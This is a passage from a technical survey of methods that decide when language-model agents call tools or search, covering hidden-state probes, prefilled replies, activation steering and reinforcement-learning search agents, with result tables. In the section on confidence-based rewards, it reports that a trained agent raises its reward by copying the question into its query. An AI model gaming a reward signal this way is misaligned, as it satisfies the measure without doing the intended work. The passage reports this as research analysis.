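On average, the method reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. (The project page gives 48%, apparently a saving of 0.48 calls per task misreported as a percentage.) The average loss in accuracy is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points. The other five models lost 3.1 points on average.

The probe probably contributed little to that gain. Llama-3.3-70B made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, with an accuracy of 88% to 89%, so it made little difference which of the two sentences the model was given. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to have helped, and a control that picked the sentence at random would show how much it helped.

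The sentences lowered accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's mistakes can't be the main cause, because lowering the threshold to 0.1 should have restored most of the skipped calls, yet accuracy stayed at 69.2%. An ordinary prompt that described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly did better than Probe&Prefill, reaching 81.4% accuracy with 2,868 calls.

Sun and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which starts the reply with the opening of either a boxed final answer or a call. At τ = 0.1, this brought Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy back to 79.9%, but with 3,561 calls. At τ = 0.5, it cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy to 56.0%. One likely reason is that a model forced to begin with its final answer can't reason first.

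The Qwen3-4B results provide a check on the break-even rule. With calls at 1 cent and wrong answers at 10 cents, the average cost per task is 1.88 cents at τ = 0.1, 1.72 at 0.3, 1.73 at 0.5 and 1.98 at 0.7, compared with 2.02 for the ordinary prompt. The best threshold is around 0.3 to 0.5, higher than the rule's 0.19. However, Sun and colleagues halve the probe's score before applying the sigmoid, which moves a probability of 0.19 to about 0.33. Anyone who sets a threshold from prices has to allow for this kind of rescaling.

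The controller can also add calls. The Llama models made too few calls on tasks with three dependent steps. On these tasks, Probe&Prefill increased the smaller model's calls by 35% and raised its accuracy from 40.2% to 60.2%. The larger model made 82% more calls, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. Simply telling the larger model that tool use was mandatory produced most of that gain, raising its accuracy to 77.8%.

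### Other signals at similar numbers of calls

Comparing controllers is fair only when they make about the same number of calls. Sun and colleagues used three other signals to choose between the same two opening sentences for Qwen3-4B:

- **Self-ask:** the probability of "No" when asked whether it can solve the task without tools
- **Verbalised confidence:** a score from 0 to 100 that the model writes
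- **First-token likelihood:** the probability that the reply opens with a tool call

The table also includes two settings without a controller. In one, the prompt allows tools "only if necessary", and in the other, it tells the model to reason first about whether it needs a tool. Each cell gives accuracy, with tool calls per task in brackets.

| Method | More calls | Fewer | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
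| Probe&Prefill | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |
| Self-ask | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| First-token likelihood | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |
| Verbalised confidence | – | – | 82.4% (0.52) |
| "Only if necessary" prompt | 85.7% (0.82) | – | – |
| Reasoning first | – | – | 83.4% (0.46) |

The probe does best in every comparison, but its lead over having the model reason first is only 1.4 points. The probe is still the better choice here because reasoning uses extra tokens and stopped the Llama models from producing any valid calls. Verbalised confidence gives little control because the model repeats the same few scores, and three of the five cutoffs produced identical results.

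The probe has an advantage over the other signals because it was trained on 900 labelled tasks of the same 15 kinds as the test tasks, so it could learn which kinds this model tends to fail. For saving calls, it doesn't matter whether the probe detects the model's own limits or just the difficulty of the task, as long as new requests resemble the training tasks.

Sun and colleagues used the same labels to fine-tune Qwen3-4B to answer directly on tasks it had solved without tools and to call tools on tasks it had failed. With 900 training examples, it reached 91.3% accuracy but made 0.95 calls per task, slightly more than before fine-tuning. With 6,000 examples, it made 1.00 calls per task. Fine-tuning worked better on Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 91.0% accuracy with 2,211 calls, compared with 88.3% and 2,128 calls for Probe&Prefill. These are two simple training recipes, and Sun and colleagues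 don't rule out that other recipes would reduce calls more.

### Six search datasets

Sun and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B a search tool and retrained the probe on half the questions in each of six datasets. The table shows accuracy on 250 test questions per dataset (63 for Bamboogle), with the total number of searches in brackets. The middle column shows results when the prompt tells the model that tool use is mandatory.

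| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | "Mandatory" prompt | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8% (263) | 44.8% (252) | 42.0% (248) |
| TriviaQA | 69.6% (344) | 68.8% (289) | 69.2% (275) |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% (802) | 26.0% (367) | 28.8% (404) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% (670) | 36.0% (312) | 39.2% (297) |
| Bamboogle | 25.4% (188) | 30.2% (78) | 34.9% (87) |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% (829) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (431) |

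Probe&Prefill made about half as many searches as the ordinary prompt on the last four datasets, but so did the mandatory prompt. On HotpotQA the ordinary prompt led to more than three searches per question, so most of the reduction probably came from fewer repeated searches, not from recognising questions that needed none. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact, Probe&Prefill reduced searches by 6% and 20%.

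Probe&Prefill was more accurate than the mandatory prompt on four of the six datasets. But with 250 questions, a three-point lead is only seven or eight answers. Each figure also uses whichever of five thresholds did best on the test questions.

### Forcing or blocking the call

Cheng and colleagues forced the token that opens a tool call when their necessity probe gave "needed", and blocked it otherwise. On arithmetic, the mismatch between when Qwen3-8B needed a tool and when it called one fell from 41.58% to 9.42%, which is the probe's own error rate.

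Most of that improvement doesn't require a probe, since never calling the tool would produce a mismatch on only 14.5% of the problems. The last column gives this baseline for each case, computed on the full datasets, while the first two columns use the held-out 30%.

| Model and task | Model decides (%) | Probe decides (%) | Never call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
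| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

The probe beats never calling in all four cases, by 26 points for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic but only by 5 or 6 for Qwen3-8B. Never calling would also be a bad policy wherever errors have serious consequences, because all its mismatches are missed calls. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the forced calls were valid or whether the lower mismatch led to better final answers.

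### Steering with a probe as the gate

The third route changes the hidden state itself. ASA, or Activation Steering Adapter, from Wang and colleagues, intervenes once, at one middle layer and the last prompt token. A small classifier first sorts the request into maths, code, search or translation. A probe for that domain then estimates p, the probability that a tool call is appropriate, and the system computes

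h′ = h + g·α·(v_domain + β·v_global)

Each v is a need direction, as described earlier, scaled to length 1. One is computed from requests in a single domain and the other from requests in all domains. The gate g is 1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between, so uncertain requests go through unchanged. The strength α was 4 in the main result.

The published rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B correspond to 96 test requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't:

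| Setting | Needed calls made (of 96) | Unneeded calls made (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| ASA | 34 | 5 |
| ASA without the gate | 35 | 48 |
| ASA with the correct domain supplied | 34 | 1 |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 |

F1, which combines the share of calls that were needed and the share of needed calls that were made, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. Without the gate, the model made a call on half of the requests that didn't need one.

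But ASA still missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, although Wang and colleagues' probes separate the two kinds of request almost perfectly. The gate can't explain most of these misses, because removing it recovered only one more needed call. The push was often too weak to produce a call, a problem that forcing the opening marker would have avoided. Steering also lowered the share of calls that named a suitable tool from 96% to 74%. ASA produced no calls from a model with 0.5 billion parameters that never called tools without steering.

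Chen and colleagues, in their study of steering at step headings, found that pushing every request away from tools can reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.93 calls per maths problem to 0.35 and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. On questions that needed current information, it went from 2.05 calls to 1.50 and lost 11 points. The loss on maths can also be large, as it was for Mistral-Small, whose accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.4%.

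A steering direction may not work for every choice an agent makes. When Okcu and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B towards a particular move in their maze, it made that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as with a random direction.

### Access and failure

All three routes read activations, which rules out models available only through an ordinary API. Token-probability triggers like FLARE's need much less access. Sun and colleagues' opening sentence works with any serving infrastructure, but the probe that selects it needs activations, so they are wrong to describe the whole method as compatible with any infrastructure. This access is becoming easier to get for open-weight models. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a program for running language models, that saves the hidden states of chosen layers and can add a steering vector. Its settings can differ for each request.

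Each model also needs its own probe, and therefore its own labelled runs. The routes differ in what else they require and in what a mistaken probe does:

| Route | Further access | Probe wrongly gives "not needed" | Probe wrongly gives "needed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Starting the model's reply | Model can still call | Model can still answer directly |
| Forced or blocked token | Control over token choice | No call | Unneeded call |
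| Steering | Changing activations mid-run | Push away from calling | Push towards calling, perhaps to the wrong tool |

Probe errors do the least harm with the opening sentence because the model can ignore it, but the model can also ignore it when the probe is right. Forcing turns every probe error into a wrong decision, so it suits cases where the probe is known to be accurate on the requests the system actually receives. Steering can fail even when the probe is correct, as ASA's missed calls show.

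Wrongly predicting that a tool is needed costs about a cent when the tool is a calculator or a search engine. When the tool deletes files or spends money, a system should also check the drafted call before running it. It could use a score like Subramani and colleagues' for this check, with a separate threshold.

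## Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, unlike the controllers described so far, which correct its decisions from outside. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training a model to search this way may change what information it stores and how it represents that information, so a probe that worked before training may not work afterwards.

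### A reward for the right answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to alternate between reasoning and searching. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between two search tags. The software runs the query, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue until it gives an answer. Training updates the model only on tokens it wrote, not on the retrieved passages.

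The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 if it doesn't. After training with a search engine, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1% over seven datasets. Retrieving once before answering scored 30.4%, and a model trained on the same data without a search engine scored 27.6%.

The model also searched more often as training went on. The prompt instructs the model to search when it lacks knowledge, but the reward does not measure whether knowledge was missing or penalize searching. Searching is therefore the better policy whenever it raises accuracy at all.

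GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, shows how this works. It compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model searches in four attempts, all correct, and answers from memory in four others, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The average advantage is 0.38 for the attempts with a search and −0.38 for those without, so training pushes the model towards searching on a question it answers correctly from memory three times in four. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which searches it could have skipped.

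The reward also doesn't depend on where a correct answer came from. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages agents to fall back on unreliable memory when a search returns too little. A judge model classified 16.0% of Search-R1's responses as relying on evidence that wasn't in the retrieved text.

### Needless and missing searches after training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, asked two similar trained agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, to answer each of their own search queries from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches, and R1-Searcher 20.2%. In the steps where they didn't search, Search-R1 made mistakes 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%. Some of those mistakes may be reasoning errors that a search wouldn't have fixed.

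Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, got a similar figure with a different method, forcing the agent to answer from the documents collected so far. On 200 HotpotQA questions, 143 of Search-R1's 523 searches came when the forced answer was already right. On ten of the questions, the agent gave a wrong final answer after a forced answer had been right. However, a forced answer can be right by luck, and the right moment to stop is hard to detect without the answer key. Luo trained a small judge model to decide from the question and documents when to stop. On 800 further questions, it prevented only 3.7% of searches, and 27 of its 69 early stops were unsafe by Luo's criterion.

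In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) cut the number of search rounds by about 11% while keeping about 98% of answer quality. They found it easier to predict how good the current answer was than whether the latest round had improved it.

An answer-only reward can lead to too few tool calls as well as too many. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports too few attempts to use tools during such training. On about 40% of the questions where some attempts used a tool, all of those attempts failed, so the reward did little to reinforce tool use. In *PRIOR* (2026), three models that had learned different amounts of tool use reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning. Access to tools made little difference to the accuracy of one model and lowered that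 of the other two.

### Branching where entropy rises

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, used uncertainty to decide where an agent should explore during training. They found that token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool result, and more after search results than after the output of Python code. Their method, ARPO, starts with several complete attempts at a question. After each tool result it measures the change in entropy from the start of the attempt, ΔH, and computes

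P = α + β·ΔH

If P exceeds a threshold τ, ARPO copies the attempt at that point and continues it in several ways. This rule is deterministic, although Dong and colleagues call P a probability. For example, with invented settings of α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, ARPO branches whenever ΔH is above 0.4.

| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of ten reasoning datasets | 56.5 | 58.3 |
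| Llama-3.1-8B, average of ten reasoning datasets | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 36.9 | 43.7 |

ARPO made about half as many tool calls as GRPO while training Qwen2.5-7B, because it splits an attempt into branches that share the calls made before the split. Two separate attempts with four calls each need eight calls in total, but if they share the first three, they need five. The agent doesn't necessarily search less after training, and the reward even adds 0.1 to a correct answer that used both search and Python.

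Dong and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy after a search to the difference between retrieved text and the model's own writing, so higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs another search. Some systems use entropy to trigger retrieval, but ARPO only needs to find places where different continuations are likely, and entropy is better suited to that.

### Rewarding confident queries

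*Search Wisely* includes the model's uncertainty in the reward. Its method, β-GRPO, finds the least probable token in all of an attempt's search calls, much as FLARE does for a draft sentence. An attempt with searches earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and that token's probability is above 0.4. A correct attempt with no searches also earns 1.

The idea came from comparing attempts by four versions of Search-R1 on four datasets. Those with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. Training with the new reward from the start failed, because the model didn't learn to search effectively. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore continued from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, once with each reward:

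| | Answer-only reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers, average of seven datasets | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Searches the model could have skipped | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Errors in steps without a search | 42.0% | 34.7% |

Accuracy rose substantially, but the frequency of needless searches hardly changed. The probabilities measure how sure the model is of the query's wording, not whether the search is needed, and a model can raise them by copying the question. In the paper's example, the trained model's query repeats the question almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99.

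*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) instead bases its training on how uncertain the model's conclusion is without the evidence. The resulting agent searched more often as this uncertainty rose. It searched less than a rival agent, HiPRAG, when uncertainty was low, but both searched often when uncertainty was high.

### Finding the boundary during training

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the need for search directly. In their preliminary runs with an answer-only reward, the model came to search in almost every attempt within 50 training steps. A fixed penalty for each search lowered accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250.

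SAAS therefore makes the penalty depend on what the model can currently do. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with it enabled.

| Correct without search | Correct with search | Verdict | Searches penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Any number | Not needed | All |
| 0 | 1 or more | Needed | Those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
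| Any other result | | Undetermined | None |

Suppose a question needs searching and the penalty is 0.1 per extra search. If three correct attempts used two, three and five searches, they earn 1, 0.9 and 0.7. Wrong answers incur no search penalty, so the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer with fewer searches. The penalties start only after accuracy has stopped improving under an ordinary answer reward. Without this delay, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

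These are averages over seven datasets, with accuracy judged by GPT-4:

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches per question | 7B accuracy | 7B searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the larger model, SAAS was about one point less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions that the model could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

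Tang and colleagues update the verdicts throughout training because the share of questions the model can answer without search changes. It rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of this increase could come from memorising answers to training questions, which wouldn't help with new ones. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) also reports that, after reinforcement learning, a model that answers questions about images got more of them right without searching. This is weaker evidence, since the number can rise simply because the model searches less.

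When Tang and colleagues fixed the boundary before training, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. They conclude that the old boundary no longer matched the model. The agent also searched slightly less, 1.07 times per question instead of 1.13. If the only change were that the model could answer more questions without searching, the agent would have searched more, because the old verdicts would have led to too few searches being penalised. The boundary may have moved in both directions, or the difference in search frequency may partly be chance. Requiring one or three correct attempts for "not needed", instead of two, also lowered accuracy by two to three points. By contrast, *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, measures need only once, before reinforcement learning.

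### Why an earlier probe could go stale

As the boundary moves, the labels that a necessity probe has to predict change. If a probe had learned the step-100 labels perfectly and kept giving the same outputs on the same questions, by step 300 it would wrongly predict that a search is needed on at least 11.6% of all questions (24.3 − 12.7), nearly half of those the model could now answer without searching.

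Training also changes the hidden states that a probe takes as input, so the probe's outputs may change too. If the states for newly learned questions move to the "not needed" side, the old probe remains accurate. If all the states shift together, the probe still ranks questions in the same order, and a few labelled questions are enough to correct its threshold. If the direction that separates questions that need a search from those that don't rotates, the probe needs retraining.

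*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied safety probes trained on base models to versions trained further by reinforcement learning alone. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But the hidden states had barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals, so the paper draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. The comparison did not include search agents, and search training could change a model more, since it teaches a new format and a new kind of action.

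Direct evidence from search agents trained by reinforcement learning is scarce. Sun and colleagues' search experiments used Search-o1, which relies on prompting instead of this training. *Search-G1* (2026) trains two probes on the hidden states of an agent that is learning to search, and uses them in the reward. The labels come from having the agent answer calibration questions without retrieval and, after a search, answer again with the evidence deleted. One probe estimates whether search was necessary, and the other estimates whether the answer relied on what the search found. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus of up to 0.5 that depends on the hidden state, and repeated searches reduce the reward.

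Search-G1 computes these scores from a frozen copy of the agent, so the agent can't raise its reward just by changing its hidden states. But the scores describe an older version of the agent until the next refresh. Retraining the probes guards against this, but doesn't by itself show how quickly an old probe fails. Search-G1 compares its agent with a version of Search-R1 that gets a fixed 0.5 bonus for correct direct answers. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probes, because the two rewards differ in other ways.

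### A before-and-after experiment

Researchers could test both whether the signal changes and whether the agent comes to use it by saving copies of a model before, during and after search training:

1. Each copy answers the same questions ten times with search disabled, which gives its current needs, and ten times with search enabled, which gives its call rate.
2. The researchers save the hidden states at the last prompt token, using the same prompt for every copy. They also save those at the end of the first stretch of reasoning, since these agents reason before they search.
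3. They train a necessity probe on each copy and test it on all the others, using new questions.

The most useful questions would be those the model learned to answer during training. Their wording is the same before and after, so if a probe read only topic or difficulty, its output on them should not change. Researchers would compare them with questions that started out equally hard for the model and stayed hard. If the old probe's average output fell from 0.8 to 0.4 on the first group but only to 0.75 on the second, it would be tracking what this model had learned. An equal fall on both groups would reflect only a general shift in the hidden states.

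Steering each copy along its necessity direction would test whether the signal affects the decision to search. If steering changed the call rate more after training than before, relative to random vectors of the same length, that would suggest that the reward had strengthened the signal's effect on the decision. The reward could do this without creating a new signal. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one fixed dictionary of features to compare a base model with its later versions. Steering the base model with features found this way recovered about 80% of the performance gain from training, so the base model already contained much of what the training brought out.

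The experiment also needs a model trained on the same questions without a search engine, like the one Jin and colleagues used for comparison. If its probe changed just as much, the cause would be reinforcement learning or the training questions rather than learning to search.
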